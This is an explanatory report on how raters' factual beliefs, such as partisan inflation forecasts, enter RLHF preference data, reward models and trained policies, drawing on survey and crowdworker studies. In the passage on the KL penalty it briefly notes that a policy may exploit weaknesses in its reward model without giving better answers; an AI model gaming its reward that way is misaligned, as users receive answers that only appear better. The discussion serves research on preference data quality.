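# How Raters' Factual Beliefs Bias Preference Data and Reward Models

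## Where do raters' beliefs enter the training of a language model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on the judgments of raters, often called annotators or labelers, about which of two answers is better. A rater's judgment depends partly on value preferences (what the rater wants or approves of) and partly on factual beliefs (what the rater takes to be true or likely). Raters can therefore pass mistaken beliefs on to the model.

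Suppose a user asks whether to fix their mortgage rate now or stay on a variable rate. Answer A recommends fixing now because it assumes that prices will rise by about 6% over the next year and that the central bank will raise interest rates in response. Answer B recommends waiting because it assumes inflation of about 2% and steady or falling rates. Two raters compare the answers carefully, and both want the user to be better off. The one who expects high inflation picks A, and the one who expects low inflation picks B. They disagree only about next year's inflation, a figure the statistics office will publish, but the dataset records this in the same form as a disagreement about tone.

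### From a choice to a trained model

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the process into three steps. The developer first trains a language model to follow instructions, then collects comparisons from raters and fits a reward model to them, and finally trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

Each comparison starts with a prompt, here the mortgage question. The developer samples two answers to it, preferably from a recent version of the model in training, since comparisons of its own answers help it most. A rater reads both and picks one. Some early projects had raters use an eight-point scale, from strongly preferring one answer to strongly preferring the other, but the developers still reduced each rating to A or B before fitting the reward model. Each comparison therefore yields a prompt, a chosen answer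 and a rejected answer. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer is often not correct. The rater only has to think it is better than the other answer.

A large collection of such records is preference data. The reward model that learns from it is usually a language model with an extra output layer, which returns a single number, the score, for any prompt and answer. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical rule from 1952, connects scores to choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, then

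P(rater chooses A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1, and the rule predicts that a rater will choose A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1)) ≈ 1/1.37, or about 73%. A gap of 0 gives 50% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Adding ten points to both scores changes no prediction, because the rule depends only on the gap.

Fitting works in the opposite direction, from choices to scores. The developer adjusts the reward model until it gives the highest possible probability to the choices that raters made. If 73 of 100 raters chose A, the best-fitting gap between the two answers' scores is almost exactly 1. If those 73 chose A because they expected high inflation, and the other 27 chose B because they expected low inflation, the gap reflects the share of raters who expected high inflation, but the next stage of training will use it as a measure of how good answer A is.

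That next stage trains the policy, the language model that users will eventually talk to. The policy writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Raters need not see these new answers. The training objective also includes a penalty that grows as the policy's probabilities for its answers move away from the starting model's, and a constant, τ, sets the penalty's strength. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that without this penalty the policy may move far from the starting model and exploit weaknesses in the reward model without giving better answers.

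Under this trade-off, the ideal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to the starting model's probability multiplied by exp(score/τ). Suppose a policy can write only A or B, starts out equally likely to write either, and A scores 1 point higher. With τ at 1, it ends up writing A 73% of the time, in line with the raters. With τ at 0.1, the odds in favor of A rise to about 22,000 to 1. A weak penalty can thus turn a majority among raters into near certainty in the model. A strong penalty limits the shift equally for well-founded and mistaken forecasts.

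Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons, most often with direct preference optimization. This method uses the same Bradley–Terry rule, so raters' beliefs enter at the same point.

### Who the raters are

Professional workforces produce the datasets behind the most popular language models, according to Lambert. Developers usually hire them through specialized vendors. The buyer and the vendor first agree on detailed written instructions. A smaller contract costs about $500,000 and might deliver data in weekly batches over six weeks. Anthropic, for example, engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing" (trying to provoke bad behavior), according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. For specialized work, companies turn to experts. OpenAI's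 *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which follows a European Union template, mentions experienced professionals who helped create data representing real-world knowledge work.

Ordinary users are also raters when a chat product asks which of two answers they prefer or offers a thumbs-up button. Some companies train on this feedback, and others use it only to compare models.

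Lambert lists as an open question whether professional raters follow their instructions or their own values. Factual beliefs raise a similar difficulty. Raters can be told to prefer the more accurate answer, but nobody knows next year's inflation rate, so on the mortgage question a conscientious rater falls back on a personal forecast. Surveys find that such forecasts differ by party, age, sex and income, so it matters who the raters are.

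Preference datasets tend to contain little about what raters believe. Liu and colleagues describe a typical record as a prompt, two candidate answers and a label for the preferred one. A well-known exception is PRISM, a 2024 dataset of conversations between 21 language models and 1,500 people from 75 countries, which also includes demographic and sociocultural information about each participant. Researchers can use it to study whether older and younger people choose differently, but age and country are at best indirect evidence of a person's beliefs, such as what they expected prices to do. Commercial data is even harder to examine. According to Lambert, no developer of an open model has yet released its full human preference data together with the methods used to collect it.

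### What human judgment still does in 2026

Three newer techniques have replaced much of the work that raters once did. AI judges compare answers in place of people, sometimes using written principles. Rubrics list the criteria for a good answer, and a judge model checks the answer against them. Automatically checked rewards are assigned without any judgment, for example by running a program the model wrote to see whether it works.

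How much of the training data still comes from people depends on the stage of training. Lambert reports that model-written text has largely replaced human writing as the source of example answers. Academic experiments find that AI preference labels perform about as well as human ones, yet the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. People outside the companies don't know the exact balance of human and AI data in the latest models.

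Developers' own documents provide some evidence that they still use human preferences in training. Anthropic's statement about preference selection, from September 2026, is direct evidence. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), updated in July, lists human-preference data in the later training of the Gemini 3 Pro family, which is now a generation old because Gemini 4 has succeeded it. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra covers data from professionals, vendors, product users and other AI models, but does not mention preference labels.

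Human comparisons can also influence training that appears automatic. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) presents a model that writes rubrics for grading long research reports. During its training, this model earns reward when its rubric ranks the report that people preferred above the one they rejected. It also receives reward signals based on the rubric's format and a language model's rating of the rubric's quality, but only the first signal comes directly from human comparisons of reports. If the raters had favored reports that matched their own mistaken expectations, the rubric-writing model would have earned reward for criteria that favor such reports. Those criteria would then have shaped the training of the report-writing model, even with no raters directly involved at that stage.

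Automatic checks keep raters' beliefs out, but they work only when there is something to check an answer against. Liu and colleagues name mathematics and coding as the natural cases and regard rewards from these checks as a complement to human feedback, because qualities such as helpfulness and tone can't be checked automatically. The mortgage question falls between these cases because its central forecast can be checked, but only a year after the developer needs the label.

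Lambert's rule of thumb for choosing between human and AI preference labels is that human data is "high-noise and low-bias", while AI data is low-noise and high-bias. The rule may hold for matters of style. On factual questions, human data is less likely to be low-bias, because raters who share a mistaken belief will all err in the same direction.

### Four sources of disagreement

When two raters choose differently, at least four things can be going on, and the mortgage question can illustrate each of them.

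Raters may hold different factual beliefs. Forecasts are the hardest case, because nobody can look up the answer, but beliefs about the present matter too. Liu and colleagues reproduce a PRISM record in which the question was who the president of South Africa is. One model answered Jacob Zuma, another answered Cyril Ramaphosa, and the participant preferred the second answer. Someone who didn't know the president had changed could have read both answers just as carefully and chosen the first.

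The raters may differ in what they value. Suppose both expect 2% inflation, but one cares more about a predictable monthly payment than about the likely saving. That rater picks A without being mistaken about the economy.

One rater may have made a random error, such as preferring B but clicking A. Or one may be answering carelessly, for example by always choosing the left-hand answer to finish the batch sooner.

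A rater's values, a mistaken belief, or a random error can each leave the same record, a single choice of A, and a developer cannot in general tell from the choices alone which one caused it. The distinction matters because each cause calls for a different response. A developer who wants the model to serve people has reason to preserve their values. Most raters would want a mistaken belief corrected, because it leads them to pick advice that leaves the user worse off. Random errors largely cancel out as the number of raters grows.

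Careless answers and answers with no real opinion behind them do not reliably cancel out. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many labels express no real opinion, since people will answer questions they have no view on or make up a preference on the spot. In two datasets, they found that raters' inconsistency leaned in a particular direction. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes, as a plausible and testable claim, that raters' mood and attention could shift labels systematically even when raters work independently.

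Filters for inconsistency do little to remove the effects of raters' factual beliefs. A rater who expects 6% inflation will probably choose A today and again next week, paying full attention both times. If most of the rater pool (all the raters whose judgments go into one dataset) shares that expectation and it turns out to be wrong, the result is belief bias, a systematic shift in the labels caused by raters' mistaken factual beliefs. Psychologists of reasoning use the term differently, for the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion sounds right.

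Standard reward modeling does not represent any of these distinctions. It pools the judgments and fits one score per answer. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) criticizes this practice because disagreement can reflect ambiguity or plural values as well as noise. Liu and colleagues note that the Bradley–Terry rule in its usual form assumes that all raters share the same preference mechanism, which consists of one scoring rule plus chance.

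A common refinement gives each rater a reliability number, β, which multiplies the score gap. If A scores 1 point higher than B, a rater with a β of 2 chooses A 88% of the time, one with a β of 0.5 chooses it 62% of the time, and one with a β of 0 chooses it 50% of the time. This suits random error and some kinds of carelessness, but not two reliable raters with opposite forecasts, because any positive β makes both more likely to choose A. A negative β would make one of them favor B, but if β is fixed for each rater, it would also reverse that rater's choices on recipes and grammar.

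More flexible models let reliability vary with the type of question, or fit separate scores for individuals and groups. Liu and colleagues note that developers must then choose what to estimate, and suggest an average over raters, a score for each subgroup, a score for each person, or some robust combination. For the mortgage question, a developer might also want the score that raters would give if they knew future inflation, but none of these four options is designed to estimate that.

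## How far do factual expectations differ by party and demographic group?

In October 2024, just before the US presidential election, Democrats in the University of Michigan's monthly survey of consumers expected prices to rise by 1.5% over the next year, while Republicans expected 3.6%. In January 2025, after Donald Trump had won the election, Democrats expected 4.2% and Republicans 0.1%. Both sets of figures appear in MNI's *US DATA* (2025), a note from a financial news service.

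Democrats and Republicans were forecasting the same national inflation rate over almost the same twelve months. In three months the gap between their forecasts reversed, from 2.1 percentage points in one direction to 4.1 points in the other. Their expectations for the next five to ten years also crossed, rising from 2.7% to 3.9% among Democrats and falling from 3.4% to 1.7% among Republicans.

Published figures for the swing match in direction but differ in size. For December 2024, MNI reports expected inflation of 3.1% for Democrats and 1.3% for Republicans. *Knowledgeable Partisans and Inflation Expectations* (Farhart and Struby, 2025) reports medians of 5% and 0% from the same survey.

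### The pattern before and since

Supporters of the president's party usually expect lower inflation than its opponents do. In *We Think That They Think*, Kamdar, Ray and Ulate (2026) tracked the gap between Democrats and Republicans in the Michigan data from 2006 onward. It stayed at roughly 1 to 2 percentage points until 2020, reached as much as 5 points during the inflation of 2021 and 2022, and settled at about 3 points in 2023 and 2024. After the 2024 election, Democrats became the group expecting higher inflation, and the gap widened to about 4 points. Strong partisans differed more than weak ones throughout.

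The parties still react to many of the same events. Hsu (2024), in *Partisan Perceptions and Expectations*, compared monthly changes in Democrats' and Republicans' consumer sentiment, an index based on questions about people's own finances and the national economy. While the same president was in office, the two parties' sentiment rose and fell together, with a correlation of about 0.85. Much of the time, then, partisans disagree more about how well the economy is doing than about whether it is improving. Inflation expectations in 2023 were a partial exception, because Democrats' expectations fell faster than Republicans' as inflation eased.

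Expected inflation rose again in 2026. The University of Michigan's *Preliminary Results for October 2026* (2026) reports that the year-ahead figure for all respondents rose from 3.4% in February, before the conflict with Iran began, to 4.7% in October. The figure fell from 4.6% in June to 4.0% in August, according to the St. Louis Fed's *University of Michigan* (2026) data page.

Party differences in consumer sentiment remained very wide in 2026. Hsu (2026), in *Sentiment, Web-Based Data Collection, and Partisanship*, reports that the University of Michigan's overall sentiment index hit a record low of 44.8 in May, with readings of 32.8 among Democrats, 40.6 among independents and 84.6 among Republicans. In early December, after the congressional elections, the overall index was 55.7, up from 51.5 a month earlier. Republicans' expectations moved in the opposite direction from those of Democrats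 and independents, according to Econbrowser's *Preliminary UMich Sentiment Upside Surprise* (2026). Gallup's separate measure of economic confidence was still below its prewar level.

Monthly comparisons between parties can be misleading because people change party. Hsu reports that when the Michigan survey re-interviews respondents six or twelve months later, about one in five names a different affiliation. If pessimistic Republicans stopped calling themselves Republicans, the party's average forecast would become more optimistic even if nobody had changed their own.

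A panel, which questions the same people twice, reduces this problem. For *Partisan Bias in Inflation Expectations*, DiGiuseppe, Garriga and Kern (2025) recruited 1,500 people through Prolific, an online platform that pays participants, and asked for their inflation forecasts in August 2024. They asked again between 19 November and 8 December, when about 1,135 took part. Democrats' average forecast rose by about 2.7 points. Republicans' average fell by 4.88 points to −1.74%, a forecast of falling prices.

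The evidence for a shift is stronger for Republicans than for Democrats. The Republican shift is statistically clear in every regression that compares Republicans with other respondents, but the change among Democrats does not differ reliably from that of other respondents when the regression treats party as a set of categories. The response format may also have affected the averages, since respondents could type any whole number, including a large negative one through the deflation option. Still, a change in who identifies as Republican cannot explain a drop of nearly 5 points among people who answered both times.

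### Twelve elections

*Seeing the Economy through Colored Glasses* (Koh, Monninger and Wang, 2026), a Bank of Canada working paper, studies the 12 US presidential elections from 1980 to 2024. It uses the Michigan survey and the New York Federal Reserve's Survey of Consumer Expectations, which began in 2013. The Michigan survey has included a party question every month only since 2017, and the New York survey has none, so the researchers had to infer most respondents' party.

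They did this with the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey that records votes and demographic details. For each election, they estimated how age, sex, education, marriage, income and similar traits predicted a Democratic or Republican choice. They then applied these estimates to respondents in the economic surveys and labeled a person a "Democrat" if the prediction was more likely Democrat than Republican.

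The researchers checked these labels against people's actual party where Michigan had recorded it. In the election cycles from 2004 to 2020, the labels were right 56.7% of the time on average, against 49.7% for labels based only on which of four US regions a person lived in. For 2024, the figures were 60.7% and 50.7%. This is a modest gain, since labeling everyone in the 2004–2020 check a Democrat would have been right about 52% of the time.

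Labeling errors this large hide much of the real difference between parties. In the 2024 check, 61% of the people labeled Democrats were Democrats, but so were 40% of the people labeled Republicans, a difference of only 21 points. If mislabeled people answer like the rest of their real party, a true gap of 10 points between Democrats and Republicans would appear as a gap of about 2. Weighting raters by imputed party would have the same problem.

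The partisan reversal is visible despite the noisy labels. In the New York survey, respondents estimate the chance that national unemployment will be higher in a year. Among the winner's supporters, this estimate fell relative to the loser's supporters by 7.4 points after the 2016 election, 7.7 points after 2020 and 11.2 points after 2024. In the Michigan data, the winning side's inflation forecasts fell by 0.4, 1.3 and 1.4 points after the same three elections.

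The last of those figures is small compared with the shift at the start of this section, when Republicans lowered their forecasts by 3.5 points and Democrats raised theirs by 2.7, a relative change of 6.2 points. Mislabeling can explain most of the gap, because it would shrink a true relative change of 6.2 points to 21% of its size, or 1.3 points. The close match is partly luck, since the time windows differ, but the imputed figures are almost certainly too low.

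People's expectations for themselves shifted much less after elections than their expectations for the country. Koh and colleagues found no statistically detectable partisan shift after 2016 or 2020 in how likely respondents thought they were to lose their job within a year, and only a weak shift of 2.4 points after 2024. On the Michigan questions, the winner's supporters gained 40 to 48 points relative to the losing side on an index of the national economy, but only 9 to 16 points on an index of personal finances. The researchers suggest that party affects personal expectations less because people know more about their own circumstances.

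### How much disagreement does party explain?

To separate party from personal experience, Koh and colleagues built a model in which people judge the national economy partly by their own situation. In simplified form,

expected state of the economy = α + λ × own outlook + ω (for Democrats only)

Here ω is a lasting difference between the parties. The general level of optimism, α, and the weight people give their own situation, λ, can both change depending on whether a person's party holds the White House. A supporter of the new president can therefore become more optimistic through a higher α or a different λ, even if their own prospects stay the same.

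The researchers fitted the model to each election cycle, then removed the partisan terms one at a time to measure how much disagreement each explained. They conclude that party accounts for no more than 10% of the differences between individuals' expectations about the economy, although they also report 20% for the 2016 election. Party had a noticeable effect in the 1980s and after 2016, but little in the three decades between. Individual differences in outlook explained more than party did, and a large share of the disagreement remained unexplained.

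A figure of 10% is compatible with a wide gap between the parties' averages. If two groups of equal size differ by d on average, and individual answers have a standard deviation of s, the groups account for d²/(4s²) of the total variance. Kamdar and colleagues report a standard deviation of 8.15 points for inflation forecasts in the Michigan survey of July 2023. At that standard deviation, a 3-point gap between the parties explains about 3% of the variance, and a 5-point gap explains about 9%.

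Party is therefore a poor predictor of what a single rater expects, but it matters more in a large pool. Averaging the expectations of 100 people from one party reduces the individual scatter to about 0.8 points, while a 3-point difference between the parties remains unchanged.

Researchers have proposed several reasons for the gap. *When News Isn't Just News* (Jeong, Jo and Shim, 2025) found that supporters of the party in power hear economic news as more favorable than opponents do. Koh and colleagues point to self-interest, since people who expected government policies to benefit their own household also tended to expect lower unemployment and inflation nationwide. Trust in the central bank seems a less promising explanation, because in early 2025 Republicans trusted the Federal Reserve less than Democrats did but expected much lower inflation (*Partisan Trust in the Federal Reserve*).

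### Income, education, age and sex

Hsu's 2024 report allows a direct comparison of party differences with differences between other groups. The table shows the size of each gap in year-ahead inflation expectations, in percentage points, under four presidents, but not which group expected higher inflation.

| Groups compared | Bush | Obama | Trump, first term | Biden, to January 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
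| Democrats and Republicans | 1.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| Top and bottom fifths by income | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Aged 35 or under and 65 or over | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| With and without a bachelor's degree | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.1 |

Until 2021, income divided people's inflation forecasts about as much as party did, and under Obama it divided them more. Party became clearly the larger divide only under Biden. A rater pool balanced by party alone could therefore still have unrepresentative inflation forecasts if it included too many people from one income group.

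Which group difference is largest depends on the question. On unemployment, the party gap was 69 points on the survey's scale during Trump's first term, while the income, age and education gaps were between 10 and 12. On personal finances, the age gap was the largest under all four presidents, at 36 to 48 points. The party gap on that question grew from 14 points under Bush to 44 under Biden.

Economists such as Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel have argued that people give extra weight to the inflation they have lived through. People who were adults in the 1970s would then expect more inflation than younger people. This could also contribute to party differences, since the average Republican in Farhart and Struby's sample was born in 1966 and the average Democrat in 1974. But the young and old differ by only 0.4 points or less in the Michigan data. Lifetime experience also changes too slowly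 to explain why Democrats and Republicans traded places within three months.

Differences between men and women also vary by party. In the 2024 election panel, DiGiuseppe and colleagues found that women changed their inflation forecasts by about 1 point more than men did, excluding changes of more than 20 points. With earlier forecasts held constant, Democratic women moved about 2.2 points further toward higher inflation than Democratic men, and Republican women moved about 2.7 points further toward lower inflation than Republican men.

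Grocery shopping is one suggested source of such differences. People who buy their household's food see price rises every week, and a 2021 paper by Francesco D'Acunto and colleagues linked this exposure to inflation expectations. In the election panel, the main grocery shoppers did not change their forecasts significantly more than other people. That result covers only the reaction to an election, so shoppers may still expect higher inflation in ordinary times.

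College graduates changed their forecasts by about 1.3 points less than other respondents, and income made no significant difference. All the traits together explained only 6% to 7% of the variation in how much people changed their forecasts, so knowing these traits would do little to identify which raters' forecasts had shifted.

### Beliefs about the past, and the role of knowledge

Partisans disagree about past inflation as well as future inflation. Farhart and Struby surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,000 Americans shortly before the 2024 election. On average, Republicans put inflation over the previous year 3.5 points higher than Democrats did, so at least one party's average was wrong by 1.75 points or more. Even so, the most common answer, 2% to 4%, was correct, as the true figure was about 2.6%.

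Beliefs about the past feed into forecasts. The researchers describe a forecaster who combines a long-run expectation with a view of current inflation:

forecast = ω × long-run expectation + (1 − ω) × ρ × perceived current inflation

In this formula, ω is the weight on the long-run expectation, and ρ measures how strongly inflation persists from one year to the next. This ω is different from the one in the Bank of Canada model. Suppose two people both use this formula with ω = 0.5 and ρ = 0.8, and both expect 3% inflation in the long run. The one who thinks inflation is now 6% forecasts 3.9%, and the one who thinks it is 2.5% forecasts 2.5%, so their forecasts differ only because they disagree about current inflation.

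In the survey, Republicans' inflation forecasts for the next year were 2.9 points higher than Democrats'. After Farhart and Struby accounted for perceived past inflation, long-run expectations and demographic differences, the gap was 0.8 points. Much of the original gap therefore comes from different beliefs about recent inflation, and claims about recent inflation in a dataset of model answers could be checked.

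The remaining difference does not seem to come from ignorance. Respondents answered questions about politics, such as which party controlled the Senate, and took short tests of economics and arithmetic. People with little political knowledge gave similar forecasts whatever their party. The gap became statistically significant only around or above the median level of political knowledge, mainly because knowledgeable Democrats gave lower forecasts. The gap was also wider among people who were better with numbers, but narrower among those who knew more economics. These patterns are tentative, because none of the estimated differences between the parties in the effect of each kind of knowledge was significant on its own.

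An earlier survey, taken around the 2022 congressional elections, showed a similar pattern. Struby and Farhart (2024), in *Inflation Expectations and Political Polarization*, found that the gap that remained after adjusting for past and long-run inflation came from people who knew a lot about politics and had little trust in others. Developers therefore can't assume that selecting well-informed raters will shrink partisan differences in belief. Knowledge of the subject may help more than general political awareness.

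### Do people believe what they answer?

Some respondents may give answers that support their side without believing them, which is called expressive responding or partisan cheerleading. Brookings' *political party affiliation and inflation expectations* notes that there is no consensus on whether survey answers represent consumers' true inflation expectations. If they do not, the gaps described above overstate how far factual beliefs differ.

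Republicans are more likely than Democrats to say that the federal deficit rose under President Clinton, although the budget moved into surplus. Democrats are more likely to say that inflation rose under President Reagan, although it fell from 10.3% in 1981 to 4.1% in 1988. Two 2015 studies tested such differences by paying people for correct answers. John Bullock and colleagues found that payment made the partisan differences smaller. Markus Prior and colleagues concluded that reported views of the economy mix factual beliefs with wishful opinions. Koh and colleagues summarize both results.

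Payment may shrink the gap between parties for different reasons. Suppose Democrats and Republicans differ by 3 points without payment and by 1 point with it. The other 2 points may have been cheerleading, which people dropped when it cost them money. But payment may also have made people think harder or try to remember a figure they had read. In that case, their unpaid answers were sincere but poorly considered, and a rater working through a long batch may well rely on quick impressions too.

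Respondents who are paid for correct answers may also guess which answer the researcher will count as correct. Someone who distrusts official statistics can report the official number to collect the payment while still believing that prices are rising faster. The gap under payment is then smaller than the gap in belief. But the gap that remains may still include some cheerleading if the payment was too small to outweigh the pleasure of supporting one's party.

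Forecasts are harder to test in this way, but Rholes and Wabitsch conclude from a randomized experiment on survey methods that most partisan disagreement over inflation is cheap talk, meaning statements that have no consequences for the speaker. Their experiment substantially reduced the difference in how supporters of the two parties responded to identical signals from the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee. They attribute the remaining disagreement to motivated beliefs, which people hold sincerely but partly because they want them to be true.

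The findings on political knowledge fit this account, since well-informed partisans know best which answer makes their side look good. But they are also the most likely to follow partisan news and absorb its version of events. Farhart and Struby favor a mixed explanation, in which people trade off accuracy against loyalty when they answer. Differences in recent television viewing explained part of the gap in their data.

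The evidence from behavior is mixed. Koh and colleagues found no lasting difference in household spending between the parties' supporters after elections, which might suggest that people did not believe their own forecasts. They prefer the explanation that spending depends on personal prospects, which changed much less. They also cite work showing that partisan differences in belief carry over into stock investments, where a false forecast can cost money.

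Two further findings suggest that cheerleading does not explain the whole gap. First, if inflation answers only expressed approval of the president, the party gap in inflation forecasts should always move with the party gap in sentiment. It usually does, with a correlation of −0.81 since 2006, but Kamdar and colleagues found that the correlation fell to about zero in 2021 and 2022, when inflation surged. Second, in a 2023 experiment by the same researchers, respondents read excerpts from Fox News or MSNBC, and members of every party moved their forecasts toward the reported figures, whichever outlet they read. They responded more strongly to opinionated coverage from their own side's outlet. Texas A&M's *How Americans Read Tariff Policy* (2026), which uses an April 2025 survey, similarly concludes that research-based information can shift household expectations, though strong prior beliefs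 limit the effect.

A substantial part of the gap is probably expressive, at least for inflation. The rest is harder to measure, and no experiment described here measures it under the conditions in which raters work.

### What do partisans think other people expect?

Kamdar and colleagues also asked respondents to predict the inflation forecasts of typical Democrats and typical Republicans. They ran three rounds of surveys on Prolific between 2023 and 2025, each with equal numbers of Democrats, Republicans and independents. Respondents generally knew which party expected more inflation, but they exaggerated the difference. In April 2025 Republicans' forecasts were about 3 percentage points lower than Democrats', and the average respondent thought the gap was more than twice as large.

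Democrats and Republicans mostly agreed about the size of this imagined gap, except just before the 2024 election, when each thought the other party expected more inflation. Both sides expected their own candidate to win, and the disagreement disappeared when the researchers asked them to suppose that a particular candidate had won. People also tended to see their own forecast as more moderate than their party's.

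Some developers might ask raters to choose the answer most users would prefer, hoping to keep personal opinions out of the ratings. On a question about the economy, raters would then replace their own forecasts with guesses about other people's, and those guesses can be more polarized than the forecasts they replace.

### From survey respondents to raters

Most of this evidence comes from surveys that asked people for a number. Raters instead compare two answers, which may contain reasons or data that change their minds. The news experiments suggest that such information could narrow the gap. But when the two answers cite opposing forecasts, each rater can find support for what they already believe. Payments reduced partisan differences on factual questions, but they can't be applied directly to forecasts, because nobody can check a forecast by the time the label is due.

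Survey respondents may differ from hired raters less than survey questions differ from rating tasks. The 2024 election panel and the surveys by Kamdar and colleagues both used paid online participants, who resemble a hired workforce more closely than a national sample does. In July 2023, the Prolific respondents expected 4.6% inflation on average and the Michigan respondents 4.7%, with a similar spread. Partisan gaps appeared in both groups, so being paid to answer questions online evidently does not remove them, although these participants received no extra money for accurate forecasts.

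The US party gap is little evidence of how raters in other countries differ. Researchers have reported partisan bias in inflation beliefs elsewhere, including South Korea, but raters from many countries would not divide into Democrats and Republicans. Even in a US pool, the developer may know only age, sex and education, and the Bank of Canada study shows that such traits predict party poorly.

The direction of the partisan gap depends on who is president. A correction that a developer estimated from Republican and Democratic raters in October 2024 would have adjusted in the wrong direction by January 2025. The size of the gap also varies by prompt, and it should matter more for questions about national inflation or unemployment than for questions about a user's own budget.

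The mortgage question from the previous section shows how timing and wording together affect whether labels differ by party. Answer A assumed inflation of about 6% and answer B about 2%. Suppose raters choose the answer whose assumption is closer to their own forecast, so they choose B below 4% and A above it. In October 2024, a Democrat who expected 1.5% and a Republican who expected 3.6% would both have chosen B, and the labels would have shown no disagreement. In January 2025, a Democrat who expected 4.2% would have chosen A, while a Republican who expected 0.1% would have chosen B.

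## Do raters' beliefs change the labels they give?

The mortgage example assumes that raters pick the answer that fits their own forecast. The most thorough test of whether people's beliefs affect their paid judgments comes from a related job, in which companies and researchers pay ordinary people to judge whether news articles are misleading. As in preference labeling, people work online, read a text and express their opinion of it as a number. Unlike next year's inflation, many claims in a news article can be checked on the day of the rating.

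### Liberal and conservative ratings of the same articles

In *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021) recruited US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers rated 368 articles on a scale from 1 (not misleading at all) to 7 (false or badly misleading). The researchers classified workers as liberal if they leaned both liberal and Democratic, conservative if they leaned both conservative and Republican, and moderate otherwise.

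The researchers randomly assigned each rater to one of three conditions. Some raters opened the article and rated it without further research. Others first had to search for evidence and submit the best link they found. A third group reviewed up to four of those links instead of searching: the most popular one among liberals, among moderates, among conservatives and overall. In each condition, 18 liberals, 18 moderates and 18 conservatives rated every article.

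For each article, the researchers averaged the 18 liberal ratings and the 18 conservative ratings separately. They then measured the correlation between the two averages across articles. A correlation of 1 would mean that the averages rose and fell together perfectly.

| Articles | No research | Searched for evidence | Reviewed others' evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 368 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
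| Flagged by Facebook, political | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Flagged by Facebook, not political | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Most popular of the day | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

The articles came from two collections. Facebook's algorithms had flagged one set as worth fact-checking. The other consisted of the most popular articles from mainstream and low-quality sites on 31 days in the winter of 2019–20.

A constant difference between groups does not affect a correlation. Adding one point to every conservative's rating of how misleading each article was would leave the figures in the table unchanged. The correlation is therefore a poor measure of total disagreement, but it is useful for preference data, where raters compare two answers and their choice can change only if the difference between groups varies from item to item.

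The correlations can be translated into choices between two items. If the two groups' averages roughly follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, the share of pairs that the groups put in opposite order is

share of pairs reversed = arccos(ρ) / π

By this estimate, if a developer had asked which of two articles was more misleading, the average liberal and the average conservative would have disagreed on about 19% of pairs when raters did no research. For the political articles that Facebook flagged, they would have disagreed on about 26% of pairs without research and 20% when raters searched for evidence. These figures are rough because many ratings sat at the ends of the scale.

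### Truth, group offset and noise

Some of that disagreement is chance, because even two groups of 18 people from the same pool will differ. To separate chance from partisanship, Resnick and colleagues describe each rating as a sum:

judgment = truth + group offset + rater noise

Truth is the article's correct rating, which nobody observes directly. The group offset is the average rating the whole group would give minus the truth, and rater noise is an individual's rating minus that group average. If an article deserves a 5, conservatives would give it 3.5 on average, and one conservative gives it 4, then the group offset is −1.5 and this rater's noise is +0.5.

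Averaging reduces the noise but not the offset. Among raters who searched for evidence, the ratings of two randomly chosen people correlated at 0.47, while the averages of two random groups of 18 correlated at 0.94. A standard formula gives the same result. If single raters correlate at r, the averages of two groups of k raters should correlate at

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

which is 0.94 for r = 0.47 and k = 18. Liberals and conservatives correlated at only 0.88, so Resnick and colleagues conclude that the two groups had different offsets.

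The formula also helps test whether research reduced noise or brought the groups closer together. Agreement between single raters was 0.42 without research, 0.46 with searching and 0.51 with reviewing. At those levels, two random groups of 18 should correlate at about 0.93, 0.94 and 0.95. Lower noise therefore accounts for a rise of about 0.01 with searching and 0.02 with reviewing, but the correlation between liberals and conservatives rose by 0.06 and more than 0.08. Most of the improvement must have come from the groups' offsets moving closer together.

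This is good evidence that factual beliefs affected the ratings, because what raters read was assigned at random and a few minutes of reading about an article is unlikely to change anyone's values. Where partisans moved closer together, at least part of their original disagreement was probably about facts.

Research barely changed partisan agreement about the popular articles, however. This may be because the researchers who assembled the Facebook collection chose only articles with a factual claim in the headline or opening lines, while the popular articles did not have to contain one. When a dispute is about slant or emphasis, a search may not settle it.

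Uneven dropout is another possible problem. Only 28% of the people assigned to search for evidence passed the qualification test, compared with 41% of those assigned to do no research, so the searchers who remained may have been more conscientious. But selection can't easily explain why partisan agreement was highest in the reviewing condition, where 39% passed, almost the same share as without research.

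Raters from different parties can also agree and be wrong. Resnick and colleagues had four journalists research and rate the same articles. When the judgments of five or more lay raters were averaged, those from people who had searched for themselves matched a journalist's ratings better than those from people who had reviewed shared links. The researchers suggest that the shared links led raters to make the same errors. Similarly, a developer who gives all raters the same background document could reduce disagreement by leading them to make the same mistake.

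### Ideology or expertise?

A group offset can come from ideological bias or from a lack of expertise, and Resnick and colleagues could not separate the two. They also could not tell whether the liberals' or the conservatives' average was closer to the truth.

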